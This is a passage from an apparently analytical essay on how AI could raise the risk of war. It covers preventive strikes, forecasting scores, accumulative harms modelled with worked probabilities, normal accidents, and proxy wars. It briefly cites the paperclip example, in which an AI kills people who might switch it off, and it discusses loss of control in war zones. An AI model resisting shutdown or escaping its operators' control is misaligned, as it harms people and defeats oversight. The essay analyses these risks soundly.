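Other researchers prefer to make attacks less tempting. Karl Mueller writes in the RAND and Perry World House collection that a state can protect its AI facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals by being open or sharing technology. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) develops protection into a plan to make American AI more resilient. If protection halved an attack's chance of success, it would double the p at which the attack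 looked worthwhile. But Hendrycks and Khoja worry that rivals could see heavy protection as preparation for a bid for dominance, so protection could also raise p.

### Whether rivalry could make the world safer

Sarah Kreps argues in the collection that a faster race might be safer if states can see each other's progress. She worries most about the long period before AGI in which governments have to guess at their rivals' abilities. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises. She thinks AGI, once it exists, could help leaders predict how a rival would interpret their actions.

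Suppose this uncertain period carries a 1% risk of war each year. The cumulative risk is 18% over 20 years but 5% over five. Brundage would object that speed raises the yearly risk, because governments have less time to talk and companies neglect safety. If the risk were 4% a year in the shorter race, the five-year total would also be 18%. Kreps is right about the total risk only if shortening the race from 20 years to five raises the yearly risk by a factor of less than about four.

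Her argument also assumes that governments can observe test results and the scale of AI training, but she admits that a state might gain by hiding its work while its rival was open. Fierce competition would strengthen the temptation to do so.

Rivalry could also help by giving states a reason to make agreements. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Companies might join to keep access to valuable markets. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a set of game models to include risks that build up for everyone, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. The Cold War is a mixed precedent. Rival governments agreed on safety measures, but Brundage notes that they set up a nuclear hotline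 only after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

### Scoring a forecast that changes its own outcome

The Brier score rewards honesty only if publishing a forecast does not affect the event. Two invented rules illustrate how publication could change the chance of an attack. If a published forecast frightens governments, the true chance might be 5% plus half of the published figure. If it leads to restraint, the true chance might be 30% minus half of the published figure.

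| Published chance of attack | True chance if alarm provokes attack | Expected Brier score | True chance if warning brings restraint | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 25% | 0.21 |
| 20% | 15% | 0.13 | 20% | 0.16 |
| 30% | 20% | 0.17 | 15% | 0.15 |

If alarm provokes attacks, 10% is the only forecast that remains accurate once published. But the forecaster scores better on average by announcing 0%, because her false reassurance makes an attack less likely. If warnings bring restraint, the accurate forecast is 20%, but she scores better on average by exaggerating to 30%. Reducing the chance of an attack is good, but because the score rewards her for doing so, it is a poor measure of whether she understood the danger.

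Forecasters could avoid part of the problem by recording their estimates privately and publishing them after the event, though a government could not then use the forecasts to prepare. They could also forecast the separate steps. Brundage's prediction about computer-based work, for example, will be easy to check in 2028 and does not directly concern war. To measure the effect of the forecasts, researchers could give a warning to a randomly chosen half of a group of officials, then ask the whole group to estimate p.

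The contacts between the United States and China in 2026 cannot settle which effect is stronger. They show that both governments consider AI important enough for regular talks, where officials can explain what they would regard as a threat. But the announced agreements set no threshold for sabotage and do not let either side inspect the other's data centres. It is also unclear whether published warnings led to the talks. If no attack occurs in the next few years, the reason could be deterrence, restraint, or that neither government ever thought p was high. Covert sabotage might also have happened without the public knowing.

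## Small harms that accumulate into systemic failure

AI could make war more likely through many small harms, none of which would look like a threat to peace by itself, as well as through single events such as a preventive attack on an AI programme. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that such harms could leave the world so fragile that even a modest shock would bring down much of civilisation.

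### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative catastrophes. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The usual example is a superintelligent AI that has the goal of making paperclips and kills people because they might switch it off. In an accumulative catastrophe, less severe disruptions gradually weaken the systems that societies depend on, until a further event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each greenhouse gas emission seems minor.

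The idea goes back at least to 2002, when Nick Bostrom described a scenario in which humanity's potential or core values slowly erode, and early choices may determine whether this happens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) discusses this scenario and makes a related argument about step-by-step progress in AI.

Kasirzadeh recommends central control to guard against a decisive catastrophe, with international monitoring of the most advanced AI projects. To guard against an accumulative one, many bodies would each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. These bodies would need to know when a society was near a threshold, the level of combined stress beyond which a system that had absorbed smaller stresses fails. Kasirzadeh leaves locating these thresholds to later research.

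*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that saying AI could cause severe disruption is a weaker claim than saying humanity could never recover. A forecast of international stability needs only the weaker claim, since a war between major powers would count as a failure even if every country eventually rebuilt.

### The 2040 scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life. Five groups of harms have built up by then:

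- **Manipulation.** AI systems produce propaganda tailored to each person and adjust it as people respond. Each success makes the next attempt easier, until rational public debate is nearly impossible.
- **Insecurity.** Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids and communications. Small laboratories with little expertise design pathogens. People can no longer tell a real message from a fake one, even when it seems to come from a friend.
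- **Surveillance and lost trust.** Democracies and authoritarian states both watch their citizens closely. People resist, governments respond with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken.
- **Economic instability.** Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Automated trading makes markets more volatile.
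- **Loss of rights.** AI systems profile people unfairly and with little accountability. Many people stop expressing dissent, so governments hear less of the criticism that might have exposed their mistakes.

The final trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. The blackouts cause economic crashes, which lead to riots. People who have learned to distrust all news do not cooperate with efforts to restore order. AI errors that had seemed minor spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

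Most of the build-up happens inside societies. Manipulation, surveillance, unemployment and the loss of rights would weaken a country even if it had no foreign rivals. The economic harms also involve relations between states, because the world has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one. Each bloc has its own technology and financial system, automated sanctions are routine, and smaller countries must join a bloc or risk isolation. Cyberattacks are both a domestic and an international problem, since criminals and governments can use the same methods. Relations between states become central only after the blackouts.

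The trigger is a weak point in the example. An attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster even in a healthy world, so the scenario does not show how much of the damage comes from accumulation. Kasirzadeh also does not say who launches the attack. This matters for a forecast of war because an attack by a criminal gang might bring governments together, while one ordered by a rival state could start a war immediately.

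Kasirzadeh only briefly explains the last link, from social breakdown to war, suggesting that desperation or opportunism would drive governments and armed groups to attack. That is possible, but a government without electricity or public support would also find it harder to mobilise an army.

### How small risks combine

Kasirzadeh gives no probabilities, so a simple model is useful for seeing what the hypothesis requires. Suppose that AI creates ten independent pathways to a major war, each with a 2% chance of causing one by 2050. Multiplying the steps of a single pathway, as in the submarine example, often gives a figure as low as this. But the chance that at least one of the ten leads to war is

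1 − 0.98^10 = 18%.

This is not yet accumulation in Kasirzadeh's sense, because each pathway could cause a war without help from the others. The accumulative hypothesis concerns stresses that do limited damage until several coincide. Imagine ten of these, such as a wave of forged videos, a market crash and a large cyberattack, each of which occurs in 10% of years. The world can absorb four in the same year, but five or more cause a major war. If the stresses are independent, the chance of exactly k of them in a year is

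C(10, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10 − k),

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k stresses out of ten. Adding the results for every k from five to ten gives 0.16%, or about one year in 600. On these figures, accumulation would be a minor concern.

The result changes if the stresses have a shared driver, one condition that makes several risks more likely at once. Tension between great powers is a plausible example. When it rises, governments may launch more cyberattacks, spread more propaganda, restrict trade and put AI systems into use with less testing. Suppose that tension is high in 10% of years, and that each stress has a 55% chance of occurring in a tense year and a 5% chance in a calm one. Each still occurs 10% of the time overall, since

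0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%.

The chance of five or more stresses is 73.8% in a tense year and 0.006% in a calm one. The overall chance of failure is therefore

0.1 × 73.8% + 0.9 × 0.006% = 7.4%,

which is about 45 times the figure for independent stresses.

If ten teams each studied one stress, each would correctly forecast a 10% chance and expect an average Brier score of 0.09, whether or not the stresses shared a driver. Separate forecasts for each pathway therefore cannot reveal the joint risk, however accurate they are. Someone has to ask about combinations directly, such as how likely a large cyberattack would be if great-power tension rose.

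Much of the existing work analyses risks separately. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps the steps from hazard to harm for six risks. Chin recognises that minor failures can interact in unforeseen ways, but maps gradual loss of control over AI and geopolitical conflict separately. Such maps are good for finding precautions against each risk, but are of little use for estimating how often the risks would coincide.

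Whether a shared driver increases the danger depends on how many stresses it takes to cause a failure, as the table shows.

| Stresses needed for failure | Yearly chance if independent | Yearly chance with the shared driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 46% |
| 2 | 26% | 18% |
| 3 | 7.0% | 10.8% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 9.1% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 7.4% |
| 6 | 0.015% | 5.0% |

In this model, the shared driver raises the risk when a failure takes three or more stresses, but lowers it when one or two are enough, because it packs the stresses into fewer years. For the same reason, the 18% figure for ten separate pathways would be too high if great-power tension drove several of them.

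A forecaster who relies on recent experience could easily miss the driver, because there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that a decade contains no tense years. In such a decade, the forecaster would see each stress about 5% of the time, with no sign of clustering. They would then put the yearly chance of failure at 0.006%, which is more than a thousand times too low.

### Shared drivers, cascades and lost safeguards

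Failures can also coincide because one causes another, which is called a cascade. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, for example, the blackouts cause the economic crashes. If two independent systems each have a 10% chance of breaking down for internal reasons, the chance that both break down is 1%. If a breakdown in either has a 50% chance of bringing down the other, that chance rises to 10%.

*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, warns that AI connects fields that used to be separate, and that failures spread more easily when everyone uses similar technology. One of its examples is farming, where AI could raise productivity but also expose food supply chains to cyberattacks and accidents that spread.

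Losing a common safeguard reduces the number of stresses the world can withstand, even if it makes none of them more likely. Arms inspectors, trusted news organisations and direct lines between governments each help to contain many kinds of trouble. If losing them lowered the threshold from five stresses to three, the chance of failure would rise from 0.16% to 7%, even if the stresses were independent. That increase is almost as large as the one the shared driver produced.

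A government that knew only that the risk was about 7% would not know how to reduce it, because the right response depends on how the harms lead to failure. If several harms share a cause, diplomacy might remove it. Diplomacy would not stop a failure from spreading between two electricity networks, but engineers might prevent that by separating them. A lost safeguard needs a replacement or a backup.

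Some conditions fit more than one of these descriptions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that failures could become correlated if essential institutions depend on the same models. If banks, grid operators and foreign ministries all used one model, a flaw in it would be a shared driver of their failures. If they also relied on that model to detect mistakes, the flaw would also remove a common safeguard.

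### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

The idea that small failures can combine into a large one owes much to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argues that some technologies are too complex for extra warnings and safeguards to make them safe.

Perrow's later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, explains that four failures caused the accident. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. More than half of the reactor core melted. The whole core might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was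 wrong.

Perrow thinks that accidents of this kind happen only in systems with two properties. The parts must interact in ways that the designers did not foresee, and they must be tightly coupled, meaning that a failure spreads before anyone can contain it. A university has plenty of unexpected interactions but is loosely coupled, since another dean can stand in for an absent one. A dam is tightly coupled, but its failures are easy to understand. A nuclear plant has both properties. Perrow calls its accidents "normal" because they are inevitable in such a system, though rare.

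Safeguards can add to a system's complexity. At Chernobyl in 1986, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Responding to the accumulative hypothesis by adding another AI system to monitor the existing ones could carry a similar risk.

Perrow also found that the two properties require conflicting styles of management. People on the spot need to handle unexpected interactions, because they can see what is going wrong, but tight coupling requires fast orders from the top. Kasirzadeh's plan to combine many local monitors with central oversight of advanced AI could run into the same conflict. Perrow saw no clear solution except to redesign the system and accept that it would be less efficient.

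Perrow's theory fits the end of the 2040 scenario better than the beginning. Blackouts, market crashes and communication failures could follow one another within days, leaving little time to intervene. But unemployment and distrust build up over many years. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a 2026 reassessment of the theory, notes that loosely coupled systems can absorb failures without becoming unstable. A slow build-up gives a society time to absorb the harms, so Perrow's work is weak evidence that gradual harms will end in collapse.

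### System effects between states

In *System Effects* (1997), the political scientist Robert Jervis similarly argues that in world politics the total effect of behaviour differs from the sum of individual actions. His essay in Czerwinski's collection *Coping with the Bounds* defines a system as a set of connected parts in which a change to some parts changes others, and the whole behaves differently from the parts.

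Two events can together have an effect that neither would have had alone. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 had such a deep effect on American foreign policy partly because it came soon after the Iranian revolution, which had already weakened American power and frightened American allies. The consequences can also be indirect. To simplify its diplomacy, Germany dropped a treaty with Russia in 1890. Russia then turned to France, leaving Germany more dependent on Austria, a weaker and less stable partner.

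Jervis's essay also describes a case that resembles an accumulative path to war, in which Japan's preparations for a war with the West caused that war. In the 1930s, Japan feared that a future conflict would cut off the foreign resources it needed, so it conquered Manchuria, fought a larger war with China and then occupied Indochina. Each move provoked resistance that made the next seem necessary. The occupation of Indochina led to an American oil embargo, and Japan attacked before its oil ran out.

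Jervis's examples are good evidence that pressures between states can build on each other, but Japan's moves were deliberate uses of force by one government. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, most of the harms are domestic and nobody needs to intend a war, so the examples give less support to the claim that such harms would add up to a war.

Drawing on Jervis's work, Monteiro (2012) argues in *We Can Never Study Merely One Thing* that if every action has several intertwined effects, scholars cannot study any one effect in isolation. Forecasters who consider AI pathways one at a time face the same problem.

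### Pathways that offset one another

Interactions can also reduce risk. AI that spreads forged videos may help detect them, and AI that finds flaws in software can help the software's owners fix them. A list of stresses that omits these benefits will overstate the danger.

Great-power tension could also prevent some stresses. A worried government may guard its power grid more closely, block foreign propaganda and cut financial links through which a crisis could reach it. Suppose tension raises the chance of each of five stresses to 55%, as before, but prevents the other five while it lasts. If each stress still occurs 10% of the time overall, the chance of five or more in a year falls from 7.4% to about 0.6%.

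Fear can also make people more careful. In his essay, Jervis draws a comparison with drivers, who slow down on a road they know is dangerous. He argues that the Cuban missile crisis did not lead to war partly because both sides believed it could. On this view, a frightening series of AI incidents might make leaders more cautious.

This works only for dangers that leaders notice, and slow ones are easy to miss. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that harm may accumulate without any single event that attracts attention. For example, an AI assistant could keep confirming a user's suspicion that other people can't be trusted, through replies that would each look acceptable to a reviewer. A period of calm can also make leaders reckless. Jervis suggests that Britain and Germany may have taken greater risks in 1914 because relations between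 them had improved after 1911.

Offsetting effects are a strong reason to distrust any estimate that counts only harms. But the benefits may arrive later than the harms or go to different countries, so the two may not cancel out.

### Adaptation and repair

Societies also repair damage, which is the best reason to doubt that small harms will keep accumulating. Perrow's own work provides evidence for this. Many technologies began complex and tightly coupled, but engineers made almost all of them simpler or more loosely coupled. Jet engines, for example, have fewer complex interactions than piston engines, and narrow flight lanes made air traffic control less tightly coupled.

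A dangerous failure usually leads to catastrophe only if several other conditions are also present. In 1984 a chemical leak at Bhopal in India killed at least 4,000 people. The US government later calculated that American plants had released chemicals with the same catastrophic potential 17 times in 20 years, but none of these releases coincided with the other conditions present at Bhopal. Perrow concludes that catastrophes are very hard to produce, though the number and size of risky systems have grown.

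Under the accumulative hypothesis, small harms from AI cause systemic failure only if society repairs them too slowly to keep the total damage below some threshold. Suppose that AI adds ten units of damage every year, and society repairs a fifth of the existing damage each year. The damage levels off at 50 units, because a fifth of 50 is ten. If failure occurs at 60 units, the harms never cause it by themselves, no matter how long they continue. But if the damage also weakens institutions so that they repair only a tenth each year, it levels off at 100 units and passes 60 on the way.

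Small harms lead to systemic failure only if they arrive faster than people can repair them, or reduce people's ability to make repairs. Kasirzadeh claims that accumulated disruption weakens a society's capacity to correct itself, even if there are partial recoveries along the way. Distrust of all news, for example, would make many other problems harder to solve. But Kasirzadeh's scenario assumes this loss of capacity and does not provide evidence that it is happening.

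To the objection that past collapses did not destroy humanity, Kasirzadeh also replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, citing COVID-19 as a local health crisis that disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now spread quickly, but it is also evidence of resilience, since trade recovered and the disruption did not lead to a war between major powers.

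### Interactions that nobody has measured

The 7.4% figure depends on the invented assumption that tension raises the chance of each stress to 55%. If tension raised it only to 30%, and the rate in calm years were slightly higher to keep the average at 10%, the chance of failure would be 1.5%. No one has the data to choose between these two assumptions. Ten stresses have 45 possible pairs and more than a thousand combinations of two or more, most of which have never occurred.

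Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, tried to cover the possible futures of AI systematically. They defined 14 dimensions, such as how fast AI develops and who controls it, with 47 possible conditions in all, which gave 15,116,544 combinations. They asked experts to rate the likelihood and impact of each condition, then averaged these ratings to score pairs of conditions.

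The exercise helps planners find futures they might overlook, but averages of separate ratings cannot measure interactions. Two medicines may each be harmless alone but fatal together, and averaging their safety ratings would not reveal this. Experts would have to judge the pairs directly, and their answers would still be opinions about events they had mostly never seen.

Kasirzadeh concedes that researchers do not yet know how to quantify accumulative risk, but regards the model's complexity as an advantage because it makes the model more realistic than the paperclip story. Kasirzadeh wants better monitoring and computer simulations. Simulations can show which assumptions matter most, as the small model above did, but their results will be guesses if researchers have to guess the strength of each interaction.

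Studying events that nearly became disasters may be a better starting point. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2019) proposes building simple mathematical models of nuclear deterrence as a complex system and testing them against the close calls of the Cuban missile crisis. Researchers could study AI incidents in a similar way, recording which other problems were present and what stopped the damage from spreading.

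People's beliefs will remain hard to model. *System effects and the problem of prediction*, a response to Jervis, argues that people act on their own fallible interpretations of events, and that outside observers cannot predict mistakes based on information the observers lack. For example, one government may interpret a blackout as an accident while another interprets it as an attack. This limits the precision of any estimate, but leaving interactions out would not help, because that assumes they have no effect.

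### What would count against the hypothesis

An explanation based on accumulated small harms can fit any outcome. After a war, someone can always find earlier harms that might have contributed to it. If no war breaks out, the harms may not have accumulated enough to cause one yet.

Perrow noticed a similar problem in accident reports. When investigators find that two conditions were present before an accident, they blame those conditions, but nobody examines the plants that had both and no accident. To test the accumulative hypothesis, researchers would have to study countries that suffered many AI-related harms, including those that remained stable. Li and colleagues add that an assessment must specify the harmful outcome and examine its relationship to AI use, since using AI can also make people less lonely or more confident.

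Researchers could test one prediction of the hypothesis without waiting for a collapse. If AI-related harms are making societies more fragile, shocks of the same size should do more damage over time. They could choose a kind of shock in advance, such as a blackout affecting a million people, and record how long services took to recover and whether violence followed. If countries with the most AI-related harm recovered as quickly as similar countries with less, and their recovery times did not lengthen over a decade or more, this would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

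They could also check whether the stresses cluster. On the figures used earlier, four or more of the ten stresses would occur together in 1.3% of years if they were independent and 9.1% if they shared a driver. Thirty years without such a cluster would have a 68% chance if the stresses were independent and a 6% chance if they shared a driver, which would favour independence by about twelve to one. Ten years without one would favour it by only about two to one. Data from many countries would speed this up, but countries caught up in the same rivalry would not count as separate cases.

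## Wars between smaller powers as a source of larger risks

Most research on AI and war concerns direct conflict between great powers, because a war between nuclear-armed rivals could do the most damage. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) ask whether researchers are right to treat all other wars as minor. These include civil wars, proxy wars, wars between smaller states, and wars between a great power and a smaller state.

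Wars between smaller powers are common. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. But this broad category includes Russia's war in Ukraine, which few governments regard as minor and which caused about 62% of that year's battle deaths.

### The hypotheses

The null hypothesis is that smaller wars matter much less than great-power war as a source of catastrophic risk as AI advances. The alternative is that their importance is within an order of magnitude, meaning at least about a tenth as great. Kempkey and colleagues divide the question into three sub-hypotheses:

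- Smaller wars make great-power war more likely.
- They raise the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism.
- They raise the expected harm from loss of control over advanced AI, meaning that AI systems pursue aims their operators cannot reliably predict or override.

For each sub-hypothesis, Kempkey and colleagues describe how a smaller war could lead to the harm. For the first two, they also break the risk into factors that multiply, then use past cases and published research to judge whether each factor will rise.

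All of these judgments assume that smaller states and armed groups will obtain highly capable AI, and the paper does not forecast when. If that assumption is only 70% likely to be true, an effect judged 65% likely may be only about 46% likely.

### Turning words into probabilities

Kempkey and colleagues express their judgments in terms that British intelligence analysts use. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for those analysts, has a seven-band "probability yardstick". PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives each band's approximate limits.

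| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts use words instead of exact figures, which would suggest more precision than their evidence allows, and they leave gaps between bands for the same reason. They also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low to show how sound the basis for a judgment is.

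Readers need to know the scale to interpret these probability terms correctly. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes an online quiz taken by more than 5,000 people, whose estimates varied more for "realistic possibility" than for any other phrase. Kempkey and colleagues use that phrase for several of their main judgments about terrorism.

Kempkey and colleagues use "somewhat likely" in many of their judgments about great-power war, but the term is not on PHIA's yardstick. PHIA tells analysts to explain any such wording, but Kempkey and colleagues say only that the term is generally one step below "likely". The step below "likely" on the yardstick is "realistic possibility", which is below 50%. They probably mean slightly above 50%, since they treat the effect as an increase.

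The percentages also describe confidence that a factor will rise, not how large the factor is. If AI is "highly likely" to increase the success rate of terrorist attacks, there is an 80% to 90% chance of some increase, which could be tiny. The percentages therefore can't be used in the formulas to calculate a risk.

### How a smaller war could become a great-power war

The first model follows a smaller war until great powers fight each other:

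P = R × I × E × (1 − D)

1. R is the rate of smaller wars that could attract great powers, for example because of alliances or valuable resources. About 5% of pairs of states account for a disproportionate share of wars, so Kempkey and colleagues recommend studying particular pairs.
2. I is the chance that great powers join on opposing sides, whether with troops, advisers or weapons. Studies of alliances found that states acted on 23–30% of all treaty obligations, but on about 75% when researchers counted only specific military commitments.
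3. E is the chance that their involvement escalates towards a direct war. In 58 cases where a great power had committed itself to defending an ally, the commitment failed to stop the adversary from escalating 41.4% of the time. That does not mean that two great powers fought in those cases.
4. D is the chance that diplomacy or restraint stops the escalation.

P is the number of great-power wars to expect in a given period, because R is a frequency, although Kempkey and colleagues call P the probability of a great-power war given a smaller war. If there are ten relevant wars a year, I is 20%, E is 5% and D is 95%, then P is 0.005 a year, or one great-power war every 200 years.

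In the model, a small loss of restraint can greatly increase the expected number of great-power wars. The number would double if D fell from 95% to 90%, but would rise by only a tenth if D fell from 50% to 45%.

The historical cases come mainly from the Cold War. The Korean War began as a civil conflict and drew in Chinese and American forces, and President Truman clashed with General MacArthur over extending the war into China. During the Yom Kippur War of 1973, the United States raised the alert level of its forces. Angola's civil war drew in Cuba, the Soviet Union and the United States.

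Kempkey and colleagues consider the South China Sea the most acute current dispute, because Chinese pressure on Philippine vessels could trigger the defence treaty between the Philippines and the United States. In Sudan, at least six outside states support the warring sides. India and Pakistan had opposing great-power patrons in their 1971 war, when the Soviet Union backed India and the United States and China backed Pakistan, although Kempkey and colleagues say this is happening now for the first time.

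### What the Cold War shows

The best evidence against this pathway is that none of the Cold War's dozens of proxy wars led to a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the danger was high but leaders managed it. They had communication channels, hours to decide, and a shared understanding of what might provoke nuclear war. Patrons also had only loose ties to their proxies, which helped contain the fighting.

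Some of the evidence that proxy wars increase nuclear danger is weak. American warning systems reportedly produced nearly three moderately serious false alarms a week between 1977 and 1984. This shows that nuclear forces were dangerous, but not that proxy wars made them so.

As with the 25 years without a nuclear war, the risk could have been substantial even though no proxy war caused a superpower war. If there were 40 proxy wars and each had a 2% chance of causing one, there was a 45% chance that none would.

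The count also depends on which countries are considered great powers. *The United States and the Causes of War* (Ellis, 2026) describes the Korean War as part of a competition between great powers that included China. Chinese and American troops fought each other there, so by that definition one of the 40 wars did escalate. Korea may be the most relevant case, since the rivalry that most worries forecasters today is between the United States and China.

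Proxies can also help prevent escalation. Between 2014 and 2022, Russia used them in eastern Ukraine to pursue its aims without a direct confrontation with NATO, and tension rose sharply when Russia invaded openly. AI may make proxies cheaper and easier to disown, which could draw in more great powers but also help them avoid fighting each other.

Kempkey and colleagues judge it "somewhat likely" that wars between smaller powers will raise the risk of great-power war as AI advances. Autonomous weapons might hit a great power's forces by mistake, and faster warfare could leave less time for diplomacy. But AI could also improve warning and crisis management, and they accept that the total increase in risk may be small.

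### How smaller wars could worsen great-power relations

A smaller war can raise the risk even if it never spreads, by making great powers more hostile or better armed. The second model is

P = M × C × W,

where C is the usual rate of great-power crises, W is the chance that a crisis becomes a war, and M is the effect of smaller wars. If M is 1, they have no effect. Suppose there is a crisis every five years and 5% of crises become wars. The risk is then 1% a year, and an M of 1.2 would raise it to 1.2%. Kempkey and colleagues assess only M.

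Kempkey and colleagues see several political reasons for M to rise. Three military governments in the Sahel, a region south of the Sahara, expelled French forces and turned to Russia. Armenia moved away from Russia after Azerbaijan's 2023 offensive, which came while Russia was occupied in Ukraine. New patrons' promises are unproven, so rivals may be tempted to test them. Wars can also make practices such as AI-generated disinformation seem normal, and great powers that cannot trust what they see will find a crisis harder to resolve. They think M is "somewhat likely" to rise through these political effects in the near term and "likely" to do so later.

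Smaller wars also create larger risks because armies use them to test AI. A Ukrainian system called Avengers scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share lessons and equipment from the war in Ukraine. Kempkey and colleagues consider it close to certain that such wars speed the development and spread of military AI.

It is much less clear whether this makes great-power war more likely. In Ukraine, cheap drones have inflicted extremely heavy losses on massed armoured attacks, and a clear advantage for defenders would discourage aggression. Much of the spending on military AI may also be modernisation that would have happened anyway. But research on past arms races finds that they are most dangerous between existing rivals, as the United States and China are. Kempkey and colleagues call the resulting increase in risk "plausible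 but uncertain and possibly modest".

### Terrorism and loss of control

The terrorism model multiplies the rate of attempted attacks by their success rate and the severity of a successful attack. The table gives the chance that each factor will increase as AI advances.

| Pathway | Attempts | Success | Severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills learned in war zones | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
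| Attack planning with AI | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI coordination between groups | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

Kempkey and colleagues conclude that smaller wars are "likely or probable" to raise the expected harm, mainly because of the first two pathways. People can learn practical skills in war zones that they cannot get from software. Mexican cartel members, for example, reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn more about using drones. But the cartels' drone attacks had risen from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, before those reports, and the skills involved were conventional.

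The second pathway supports the conclusion less strongly. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that AI is the main cause of the risk from AI-assisted planning, and that wars only add to it by producing more experienced and radicalised people. Much of that risk would therefore exist even without wars. Terrorists would still need to obtain materials and carry out an attack undetected, which has usually been harder than finding instructions.

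Kempkey and colleagues consider it plausible that wars between smaller powers could lead to loss of control of AI, and they call this a priority for further research, but the evidence is too thin for them to give a formula. They suggest that armies under pressure may deploy AI before making it safe, and that weakened governments may give it work and powers that officials once had. Outsiders might then struggle to detect a failure in a war zone or get access to shut the system down. But commanders may prefer predictable weapons, and AI could help a weak government keep better records and supervise its officials.

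### Why there is no comparison with great-power war

Kempkey and colleagues judge the null hypothesis poorly supported for great-power war and terrorism. But they do not estimate the risk of great-power war from all causes, so they cannot say whether smaller wars contribute half as much risk or a thousandth. They use the order of magnitude only as a reason to investigate, and say that people who consider smaller wars a minor source of risk should now have to argue for that view.

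That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The null hypothesis is about size, but nearly all of the paper's judgments are about direction. Those judgments would treat a 1% increase and a tenfold increase the same way, though only the tenfold increase would give a government much reason to move money from one problem to the other. The paper shows that nobody has established a large gap, but not that the gap is small.

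A comparison would also need a rule for wars that spread. If a smaller war grows into a great-power war, the deaths could count towards either category or both. If they count towards both, smaller wars meet the one-tenth standard whenever at least a tenth of the great-power risk comes from smaller wars that spread. That seems quite possible, since smaller conflicts preceded or overlapped with the most destructive great-power wars of the twentieth century.

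### What multiplication hides

Breaking a risk into factors makes an argument easier to check, because critics can say which factor they dispute. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) approved in principle of a similar framework, which breaks terrorism risk into threat, vulnerability and consequences. But Cox (2008) objects in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that simply multiplying the three ignores correlations between them. Brown and Cox (2011) add in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that these correlations can reverse a ranking of risks.

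The same thing could happen with the model of proxy wars. Suppose a region has two equally common kinds of war. Great powers join 80% of the first kind, but only 1% of those they join escalate. They join 20% of the second kind, and 9% of those escalate. The average rates are 50% and 5%, which multiply to 2.5%, but the true risk per war is

0.5 × (80% × 1% + 20% × 9%) = 1.3%.

In another region, every war has a 50% chance of involvement and a 4% chance of escalation after that, so the risk is 2%. Multiplying averages would wrongly make the first region look more dangerous. As in the submarine example, a forecaster needs the probability of each step given that the earlier steps have happened, but will rarely have it when the figures come from separate studies.

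The terrorism model has a related weakness, because attackers respond to their chances of success. Kempkey and colleagues think war-zone training is unlikely to increase the number of attempts, since it improves skill rather than motivation. But Cox argues that attackers adapt to what they learn, which suggests that training could lead to more attempts. If training doubled the success rate, and the better odds led groups to make 50% more attempts, expected harm would triple.

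Kempkey and colleagues recognise that their pathways may reinforce each other or share drivers, which could make their separate assessments too low or too high, but they do not model this. They identify five conditions that appear in several pathways: the quality of information, the time available for decisions, great powers' perceptions of threat, the spread of AI capabilities, and the erosion of norms. They recommend working on these conditions first because improving one could reduce several risks. That is sensible, but a condition that appears in many pathways may have only a weak effect in each.

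### How an effect could change sign

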